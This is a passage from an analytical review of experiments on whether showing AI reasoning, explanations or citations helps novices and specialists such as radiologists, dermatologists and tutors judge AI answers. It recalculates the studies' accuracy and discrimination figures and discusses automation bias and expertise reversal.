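| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly but didn't improve their accuracy. It also didn't help them recover from the AI's mistakes. When a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7 per cent both before and after the explanation.

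The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit. Students who had already considered the AI's answer may also have been reluctant to change their minds again. About half of the explanations were heatmaps (coloured overlays showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI) rather than step-by-step reasoning.

A larger experiment avoids some of these problems. The researchers gave another 100 students similar puzzles and showed the answer and any explanation together. The AI solved six of the ten puzzles correctly. Students who worked alone scored 24.6 per cent, and those with AI help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, but written explanations did not significantly improve scores over the answer alone. A written explanation of a visual pattern may be hard to check because the reader has to turn the words back into shapes.

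Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied how people judged their own performance. They had 559 American crowdworkers answer ten LSAT-style questions with an AI that was right on five. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, a summary of its reasoning with the answer, or the full reasoning trace followed by a button that revealed the answer.

| Average out of 10 | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
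|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

People who read full traces overestimated themselves the most. Their estimates were no higher than anyone else's, but they had answered fewer questions correctly without realising it. Confidence in individual answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. Both kinds of reasoning raised trust in the AI, from 3.61 to about 3.8 on a five-point scale.

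The lower scores may have causes other than the length of the traces. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They matched the two models on whether their answers were right, but not on how clearly they wrote. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the answer, and some may not have pressed it.

Summaries showed no gain in accuracy over bare answers, and this comparison is cleaner because GPT-5 produced both. The summaries may still have changed how often people accepted the AI's answers. When an AI is right exactly half the time, following it more often barely changes accuracy, because people gain about as many right answers as they lose.

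This result is hard to reconcile with the large benefit that Cohen and colleagues found on similar questions, though motivation may partly explain the difference. Cohen's students were paid for each correct answer, while the crowdworkers received a fixed rate, plus a small bonus if they estimated their score accurately. By their own descriptions, 27.5 per cent of the crowdworkers with summaries and 35.3 per cent of those with full traces relied mainly on the AI for answers. The crowdworker study, which was larger, is probably the better guide to what happens when people have little reason to read carefully.

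### Flaws that readers miss

Reasoning can help people catch a wrong answer only if they notice what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowdworkers a picture of a social situation, an AI's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts contradicted the label in the dataset. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted flaw.

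Participants noticed 69.0 per cent of contradictions and 66.3 per cent of invented details, but only 39.4 per cent of missing steps. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the sound reasoning. Missing steps, the flaw participants noticed least, were the most common flaw in reasoning from the six models the researchers examined. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the AI almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Missing the flaw may not have caused this trust, since people who already trust the AI may read less critically.

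Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0 to 40.5 per cent. Trust stayed the same. The researchers interpret the drop as reduced scrutiny, but the percentages seem to include responses to sound reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm. So the confident wording may have made people less willing to object without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

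People also judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, only 4 per cent reported an error in it if the verdict was right, but 27 per cent did if the verdict was wrong. Flaws in the reasoning mainly reduced agreement with verdicts that were right. On a seven-point scale, contradictions lowered average agreement with right verdicts from 5.86 to 4.62, but with wrong verdicts only from 2.54 to 2.45, though agreement with wrong verdicts was already low and had less room to fall.

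Most adults have their own views about everyday morality, and these participants could see the picture, so they weren't really novices. And because everyone saw some reasoning, the experiment can't show whether they would have judged the verdicts better without it.

### Is the prediction about novices right?

Displayed reasoning seems to make novices better judges only when they can check the steps, which takes some knowledge. The LSAT experiment is the strongest evidence for the prediction, because many students who could not solve a question could apparently still judge a solution. But those students knew enough to follow and test an argument. For people who don't, the results look more like the rival prediction, in which reasoning persuades without informing. Only experiments that directly compare people with different levels of knowledge can show how much someone needs to know for displayed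 reasoning to help.

Access to evidence probably lets more people benefit from displayed reasoning. A reader who knows nothing about wind turbines can't judge an argument about how much energy they produce, but can check whether the AI describes a source accurately. This helps only if the source is reliable and the reader opens it.

Whether greater acceptance helps also depends on the AI's accuracy. In the car study, the fullest display raised acceptance of right answers by 9.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.4, compared with showing the answer alone. If people behaved the same way with other AI systems, that display would raise their accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 47 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right only a quarter of the time, it would lower their accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

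Most current AI systems are right far more often than that on everyday questions, and the researchers often had to select questions to get enough wrong answers. Reasoning that encourages people to accept the AI's answers will therefore often leave novices with more correct answers, but it won't help them spot the wrong ones. Someone who can't check the steps would do better to find out how often the AI gets such questions right, or to ask it for a source they can read themselves.

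## Does displayed reasoning distract specialists, anchor them or help them?

In the few experiments on practising professionals, displayed reasoning has helped a little or made no clear difference. Wrong AI answers mislead specialists, sometimes badly, with or without an explanation. The expertise reversal effect would predict that even correct reasoning makes experts perform worse. There is almost no sign of this, although hardly anyone has looked for it carefully.

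### Four possible outcomes

Distraction is the outcome closest to the expertise reversal effect found in education. The expert spends time and effort reconciling the AI's steps with their own, and judges less well even when the AI is right. Anchoring occurs when the reasoning draws the expert towards the AI's answer, which does harm only when that answer is wrong. The expert may also dismiss the AI's advice altogether, even when it is correct. Alternatively, the reasoning may help the expert tell right answers from wrong ones.

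Suppose an expert who sees only an AI system's answers accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The other rows in this table are invented examples of what those rates might be when the AI also shows its reasoning.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Distraction | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Anchoring | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
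| Dismissal | 75% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Help | 95% | 20% | 2.5 |

A study in which the AI is always right can't detect anchoring, and can't easily distinguish distraction from dismissal, because both make experts reject more right answers. If the AI is sometimes wrong, a dismissive expert also rejects more of the wrong answers, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) stays the same, while a distracted expert's d′ falls. Response times also help distinguish the two, since distraction should slow experts down and dismissal may speed them up. The outcomes can also occur together, as when an expert gets tired of reading the AI's steps and starts to ignore its advice.

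Measuring the effect of displayed reasoning requires comparing people who see it with people who see only the AI's answer. Most medical experiments make other comparisons, such as between having an AI system and not having one, or between correct and incorrect advice. They show how far professionals follow AI, but not whether seeing its reasoning made a difference.

### Radiologists with and without the steps

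Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, each from a short description and one or two scans, and typed in the diagnosis instead of picking it from a list.

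The study compared radiologists who had no AI help with radiologists who saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a plain answer, a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Those who saw plain answers scored 5.0 points higher and those who saw lists scored 2.5 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step group therefore scored 7.2 points higher than the plain-answer group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

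Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists spot and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the steps are compared with the lists, but not with plain answers.

| | Plain answer | Step-by-step | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
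| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

The ranges exist because the researchers report separate figures for cases where the AI's explanation was correct and cases where it wasn't. The percentages and group sizes imply how many cases each figure covers, so the figures can be combined. Overall, radiologists shown plain answers followed about 89 per cent of right diagnoses and 28 per cent of wrong ones, while those shown the steps followed about 92 and 30 per cent. That gives a d′ of 1.8 for plain answers and 1.9 for steps, which is hardly any difference.

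The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from cases the AI got right. Among radiologists who saw the steps, the AI was right and the radiologist agreed with it in about 74 per cent of all assessments, compared with 67 per cent among those who saw plain answers, a difference as large as the whole gain. Part of the gain is unrelated to how people read explanations, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. That one case could have raised the radiologists' accuracy by up to about 4 points.

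The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they controlled statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists with the steps still did significantly better than those with plain answers. When they kept only the cases on which all three versions of the AI were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists with the steps scored 94.0 per cent and those with plain answers 89.6 per cent, and the steps no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this second check excludes the cases where AI support mattered most, but those are also the cases where the AI's accuracy differed between the groups.

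This is weak evidence that reasoning helps specialists and somewhat better evidence that it doesn't distract them. A distracted radiologist should follow fewer correct diagnoses, and these radiologists followed slightly more. The same seems to hold for specialists working in their own subspecialty, where an explanation is most likely to be redundant. They scored 13.0 points above the group without AI with reasoning steps and 7.9 points above it with plain answers.

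However, the explanations averaged only 189 words, which an expert can probably skim easily. Even the plain answers averaged 63 words, often because GPT-4 restated the case. Nobody had to read a trace with hundreds of steps.

The lists did much worse than the step-by-step explanations, although they were only slightly longer. Radiologists who saw a list usually accepted the first diagnosis when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where it was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing options makes people less likely to think of others, but that can't explain why radiologists didn't choose the second option in those three cases. The AI was also wrong about different cases in different groups, which may explain some of the gap.

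### Heatmaps and other explanations

Before language models were common, the explanations beside a medical AI's answers were usually heatmaps laid over the scan. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best known experiment on these, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge why patients' breathing was failing, and randomly chose which of them would see heatmaps.

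For some of the patients, the clinicians saw predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. One version predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith published by the researchers' university, reports that the heatmaps showed the AI using irrelevant features, such as low bone density. An attentive clinician should have been able to see that something was wrong.

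The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working without AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes the study of neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans.

| Professionals | Explanation | AI's answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | Step-by-step text | +5.0 | +12.2 |
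| 457 hospital clinicians, ordinary AI | Heatmap | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| 457 hospital clinicians, biased AI | Heatmap | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Heatmap | +5.2 | +6.0 |

Accuracy was a little higher with the explanation than with the answer alone in every row, but the difference was significant only for radiologists. With the biased AI, clinicians lost 11.3 points of accuracy, and heatmaps recovered 2.3 of them (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect, but they are unlikely to have lowered accuracy by more than about 3 points.

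These studies did not test step-by-step reasoning. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the AI relied on, but the clinician has to work out why, as Sarah Jabbour pointed out when the study appeared. It also takes only a second or two to look at, so it has less potential to distract than a page of text.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Seeing the AI's suggested doses changed what they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation of which factors had mattered most did not increase the suggestions' influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were were also unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their decisions.

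Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showed 28 physicians, half of them blood specialists, text from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Each physician diagnosed five patients three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally after reading its reasoning. Diagnoses improved after the list, though not significantly among the specialists, who had started with high scores. The reasoning produced no significant further change.

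Reading the reasoning also didn't undo the effect of a bad list. Physicians who saw a list without the right diagnosis were much less likely to improve, both before and after they read the reasoning. A list can't supply a diagnosis that isn't on it, so this result is unsurprising and doesn't show that the reasoning misled anyone. The order of the steps also limits what the experiment can show, because physicians had already committed themselves twice before they saw the reasoning and may have had little interest in changing their minds again.

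### Specialists who follow wrong advice

The other experiments didn't vary the reasoning, but they show how readily specialists accept a wrong answer, a harm that displayed reasoning might reduce or increase.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, and rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong.

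Only the correctness of the suggestion varied. Every radiologist used the same interface, and pictures published by Imaging Technology News (2023) show that it had a heatmap that could be switched on and off. If the heatmap was available throughout, it evidently didn't prevent the damage, but nobody can tell whether the radiologists would have done better or worse without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, also points out that the system was simulated. It started with no errors and was then wrong about nearly a third of cases, a pattern that is rare in real screening software.

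Language models can do similar damage. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

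These physicians scored 14 points lower than the others on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. If their scores fell only on the three cases with errors, they fell by about 28 points on each. As in the mammography experiment, the researchers varied only whether the advice was correct.

Pathologists have resisted wrong advice much better. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists did worse by adopting it in only 12. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their second estimate fell on the other side of a clinical threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. But 38 of those changes were from right to wrong and 29 from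 wrong to right, so on this measure the experts would have done better to ignore the AI.

How easily the AI's answer sways specialists depends on the task. A BI-RADS category is partly a matter of degree, so a radiologist who hesitates between two may see no harm in choosing the one the AI shows. A pathologist who can see a particular type of cancer under the microscope has more reason to keep their own diagnosis when the AI disagrees.

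### Does supporting material make wrong answers more persuasive?

Wrong answers might do more harm when they appear well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, nearly half of whom had practised for at least ten years after residency. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its citations. They also judged whether each cited source supported the answer, under instructions to ignore whether they thought the answer was right.

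Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's answer when switching could have changed the result.

| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

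When physicians saw no support for an answer, they resisted bad advice well but also passed up most of the good advice. When they thought a source supported the answer, they usually switched to it whether it was right or wrong, and the gap between their switching rates for right and wrong advice shrank from 26 points to 12. The perceived support seems to have persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad.

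This isn't proof, because the supporting citations weren't randomly assigned. Physicians who already find an answer convincing may read its sources generously, and wrong answers with plausible sources may tend to come from harder questions. Every physician also saw citations, so the study compares AI help with no help and doesn't test AI answers without citations. It was reasonable for the physicians to rely on the sources, since the AI was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But trusting a usually reliable signal makes its occasional failures more harmful.

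Text explanations provide a little more direct evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, though a fair number of the explanations contained errors. Without separate results for right and wrong diagnoses, we can't tell whether the explanations anchored physicians or just made them less likely to dismiss good advice.

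### Correct advice that experts ignore

Specialists can also do worse by trusting AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with access scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without access. Some physicians presumably saw good advice and rejected it, though others may have asked poor questions and never received any.

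The gap isn't inevitable. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians who had a specialised reasoning model were 21 points more accurate on rare diseases than physicians who had only the internet. Perhaps doctors are more willing to take advice on diseases they have never seen. Both trials varied access to an AI system, not what the system displayed, so neither shows whether displayed reasoning makes experts more or less likely to dismiss its advice.

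*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes from physicians' views of AI diagnoses that doctors are unlikely to adopt one in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. But the intensive care experiment found that what people say about explanations is a poor guide to how explanations affect them.

Constant advice can also make experts less willing to accept it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised them every time or gave no advice on some decisions, chosen at random. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes gave none. When it always advised them, they accepted less and less as the session went on, although the advice was always sound.

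The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgement. This closely resembles the cross-checking that seems to have hurt the Shakespeare professionals, but here participants dismissed the advice rather than being confused by it. They weren't financial professionals, and the experiment varied whether they got advice, not whether they got reasoning. Still, Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments found AI output so much work to reconcile with their own readings that they began ignoring it. Long explanations could plausibly have the same effect.

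### Redundancy or persuasion?

If experts are harmed by redundancy, they should do worse with the reasoning when the AI is right, especially on cases they find easy, whereas if they are harmed by persuasion, they should do worse with it when the AI is wrong. In these studies, experts' accuracy clearly fell only when the AI's output was wrong. When the AI was working normally, experts did slightly better with explanations or about the same.

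The harm that researchers have found comes from specialists being persuaded, mostly by the AI's answer. Removing the heatmaps didn't protect clinicians from a biased AI, and radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with plain answers as with step-by-step explanations. The dermatology results hint that reasoning may make a wrong answer more persuasive, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that had tested whether fluent text from language models makes automation bias worse.

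Of the four outcomes, help has the best support as an effect of the reasoning itself, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from one experiment. In that experiment, specialists who saw an explanation did better because they followed correct diagnoses more often. They were no better at catching wrong ones than specialists who saw no explanation.

The evidence against redundancy is weaker than it may look, because the explanations were short or easy to ignore. Few of the studies report how long professionals spent on them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a diagnostic chatbot at a primary care clinic but didn't show doctors its reasoning traces, largely because they were too long to read before seeing the patient. The traces might well have distracted the doctors if they had been made to read them. A fair test would use routine cases,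 give specialists long, correct reasoning that they couldn't skip, and measure their time as well as their accuracy. I expect such reasoning would slow them down more than it would reduce their accuracy, and would make some of them stop reading.

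## When experts and novices see the same AI reasoning, does the benefit reverse?

There is no convincing evidence so far that the same AI reasoning makes novices better judges and experts worse ones. One experiment's results fit this pattern, but the apparent harm to the more knowledgeable group comes from 11 judgements. In the other experiments, the two groups either responded similarly or differed in ways that did not amount to a reversal.

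These experiments have a big advantage over separate studies of novices and specialists because everyone gets the same task and the same AI. If crowdworkers in one study gain nothing from AI reasoning about car prices and radiologists in another gain a little from AI reasoning about scans, the difference could be due to the tasks rather than the participants' expertise.

### An apparent reversal on exam questions

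Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. The last two groups saw arguments written afterwards, one group only for the answer and the other both for and against it. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

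Before seeing the AI's answer to a problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The paper gives the accuracy of their judgements at each level of familiarity. The number of judgements behind each percentage, shown in brackets below, is calculated from the paper's other tables.

| Correct judgements | Answer only | With trace | With summary |
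|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer" | 80.0% (28 of 35) | 63.6% (7 of 11) | 79.2% (19 of 24) |
| "I might be able to solve it" | 47.4% (46 of 97) | 61.7% (58 of 94) | 51.8% (43 of 83) |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% (28 of 60) | 58.9% (56 of 95) | 57.0% (53 of 93) |

With the reasoning trace, people who said they knew the answer did 16 points worse, while people who couldn't solve the problem did 12 points better. The expertise reversal effect predicts this pattern, and the interaction of 29 points is large.

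However, two more correct judgements would have turned 7 out of 11 into 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent, and the harm would have disappeared. Palod and colleagues don't report a test of the interaction. A rough test that treats all the judgements as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 64-point difference in the predicted direction to a 7-point difference in the opposite direction (p = 0.11). Neither the loss nor the gain is significant on its own. The true uncertainty is larger, because the judgements came in batches of eight from the same people.

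The summary caused almost no harm to people who knew the answer. This counts against the idea that any redundant reasoning hurts knowledgeable people, though it may be that only long reasoning does. The paper's example trace contains a solution to an integral, followed by two expressions of doubt about the method and, at the end, a discussion of how to format the letter A. Someone who already knew the answer could reasonably find that more distracting than a two-paragraph summary.

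The "experts" and "novices" in this comparison also followed different procedures. People who said they knew the answer had to choose it and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, while everyone else went straight to the AI's answer. Committing to an answer first may have made the "experts" harder to persuade, whatever they knew.

Many of them also didn't know the answer. When they saw only the AI's answer, they accepted all 17 right answers but also 7 of the 18 wrong ones. Someone who knew the answer would have rejected nearly all the wrong ones.

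The people who claimed to know the answer may also not have been comparable across groups. They made 18 per cent of the judgements in the answer-only group but only 6 per cent in the trace group. Random assignment should have made these shares similar, since participants rated each problem before seeing its trace. Perhaps a few very confident people happened to be assigned to the answer-only group. Reading one or two long traces may also have made people more modest about the next problem, or they may have learned that claiming to know the answer meant extra questions.

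### Were the traces persuasive but not informative?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and later justifications are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. The table gives the study's acceptance rates for all participants and d′ calculated from those rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
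| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The paper's conclusion doesn't fit the traces very well. People who saw traces accepted 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw no reasoning, and no more of the wrong ones. Both groups accepted a lot of wrong answers. According to the paper, only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination between right and wrong answers, yet d′, which measures this, was about as high with traces. "Persuasive but not informative" better describes the one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, although they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

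These figures don't prove that the traces were informative either. The increase in d′ from 0.16 to 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could be due to chance. Even with the traces, participants judged only about 60 per cent of answers correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Participants' ratings of the reasoning are better evidence that it persuaded them. After each judgement, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that when people found it helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. People were therefore much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't find the reasoning helpful. Some of this difference may arise because people who had just rejected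 an answer were probably less inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

### Tutors and non-tutors

A larger experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared how well 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise recognises a student's effort on something specific, so "good job" doesn't count. After a short training module on this, participants judged 20 responses in each of five formats, including one without AI, one with a label from GPT-4 saying whether the praise was effective, and one with the label and a written explanation. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 responses.

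| | Tutors, label only | Tutors, label and reasoning | Non-tutors, label only | Non-tutors, label and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 79.4% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Seconds per judgement | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

Reasoning made both groups follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Across the whole sample, both increases were significant but the effect on accuracy was not, so "persuasive but not informative" seems about right here. Calculated from the group averages, d′ fell slightly, from 0.41 to 0.34 for tutors and from 0.42 to 0.37 for non-tutors.

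With reasoning displayed, over-reliance rose by 9.0 points among tutors and 4.2 among non-tutors. Tutors also improved more when the AI was right, by 5.0 points compared with 1.9. They had followed the AI less to begin with, so they had more room to change. The larger rise in over-reliance is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning is more dangerous for experts. Chen and colleagues don't report whether reasoning affected the two groups differently, and with only four wrong labels per person in each format, a gap of about 5 points in over-reliance could easily be chance.

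The reasoning raised tutors' accuracy by 2.3 points and non-tutors' by 0.6, whereas in a reversal non-tutors would gain more. Based on the published standard deviations, a cautious 95 per cent interval for the difference between those gains runs from about 5 points in favour of non-tutors to 8 in favour of tutors. A large reversal in accuracy, with non-tutors gaining 5 points and tutors losing 5, is therefore unlikely on this task. The explanations also slowed the two groups by similar amounts, about 4.5 seconds for tutors and 5 for non-tutors.

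The tutors were no better at the task than the non-tutors. Without AI, they judged 69.6 per cent of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4 per cent for the non-tutors, a difference that was not significant. The training module may have given the non-tutors most of what they needed, and the tutors were mostly in their early twenties. The experiment therefore compares people by job rather than by how much they know about effective praise.

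Chen, the study's first author, calls the results a "paradox of expertise" in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, a 2026 summary of this and later work, and suggests that experts' deep knowledge led them to override the AI even when it was right. A simpler explanation is that the tutors were harder to convince but no worse at telling good advice from bad. When they saw only a label, they followed fewer right labels than non-tutors and also fewer wrong ones, and the two groups had almost the same d′. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, being harder to convince lowers accuracy.

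The 2026 summary also says that novices outperformed experts when AI was present (p = .021). In the original paper, that p-value comes from comparing the two groups across all formats, including the one without AI. The test of whether AI helped one group more than the other was not significant (p = .341).

### Birdwatchers and bad explanations

If experts can use displayed reasoning to find errors, a bad explanation should mislead them less than it misleads novices. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this with bird identification in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI). They recruited 136 people, mostly through birding and conservation groups and among workers in related fields, and used a six-bird test to sort them into experts and non-experts. The 83 experts averaged 84 per cent and the 53 non-experts 39 per cent.

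Participants identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer with an explanation. The AI was right about six. For some participants, the explanation was a sentence describing the bird's features, such as a yellow belly and grey head. For others, it was three photographs of birds that the AI classed as similar.

Half of the explanations were incorrect, meaning they didn't match the species the AI had named. So when the AI was wrong, a "correct" explanation was one that consistently supported its mistake, such as three photographs of the wrong species. The table gives the results for people who saw photographs.

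| | Photographs matched the AI's answer | Photographs didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer | 56% | 40% |
| Non-experts who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer | 91% | 65% |
| Experts who were right resisted the AI's wrong answer | 29% | 57% |
| Non-experts who were right resisted the AI's wrong answer | 4% | 6% |

When the AI was right, mismatched photographs made both groups less likely to accept its answer, and the effect was larger for non-experts. When the AI was wrong, experts kept their own right answer twice as often with mismatched photographs as with photographs that supported the AI's mistake; non-experts almost always gave up their right answers. This fits the prediction that experts can use the material beside an answer to catch an error, but it also shows that a consistent argument for a wrong answer can make them give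 up a right one. The correctness of the explanation made much less difference with written descriptions.

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) analysed the same participants more fully. When people could correct a mistake by following the AI, a correct explanation had a significantly larger effect on non-experts than on experts. The effect did not differ significantly between the two groups when people had to resist wrong advice, or for overall accuracy. With wrong advice, this may be partly because the non-experts' results were so close to zero that they could hardly have got worse.

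In the bird study, non-experts who saw photographs scored 49 per cent with correct explanations and 37 per cent with incorrect ones, but the analysis didn't establish that their accuracy suffered more than the experts' did. Later papers can make this sound more definite. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly for non-experts.

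The 2025 analysis also compares two formats, which is closer to expertise reversal in its original sense. Using photographs instead of sentences had a significantly different effect on how often experts and non-experts took up right advice (p = .040). Judging by the averages in the 2023 paper, experts took it up about equally often with either format, at 48 and 46 per cent, while non-experts took it up less often with photographs (78 per cent) than with sentences (88 per cent). That is at most a partial reversal, and there was no such interaction for accuracy.

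Everyone in the study saw an explanation, so it can't show whether experts or non-experts would have done better with the AI's answer alone.

### Doctors, game players and insolvency professionals

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with physicians from other specialties. Everyone received correct diagnostic advice, and some also saw a mark on the X-ray showing what the advice referred to. The physicians from other specialties benefited considerably from the marked AI advice, and the benefit varied with expertise. This supports the prediction that explanations help novices, but it doesn't show that they harm experts. Because the advice was always correct, the experiment couldn't have detected anchoring.

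In Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues' *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019), 529 people played a decision-making game with advice from an automated assistant that sometimes made errors. People who said they were more familiar with this kind of game reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. Explanations persuaded only those who reported very low familiarity to take more of the advice. However, showing explanations to people who reported more familiarity led to automation bias, so self-reported familiarity offers little protection against it.

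In the oldest of these studies, *The Differential Use and Effect of Knowledge-Based System Explanations in Novice and Expert Judgment Decisions* (2006), Arnold, Clark and colleagues gave 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. People were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available. The juniors used the general explanations offered during data entry more than the seniors did, while the seniors mostly opened explanations of the recommendation itself. So the experts still used the reasoning, but chose the part that would help them judge the conclusion. However, the experiment is more informative about how often people followed the system than about how well they judged it.

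### Who counts as an expert?

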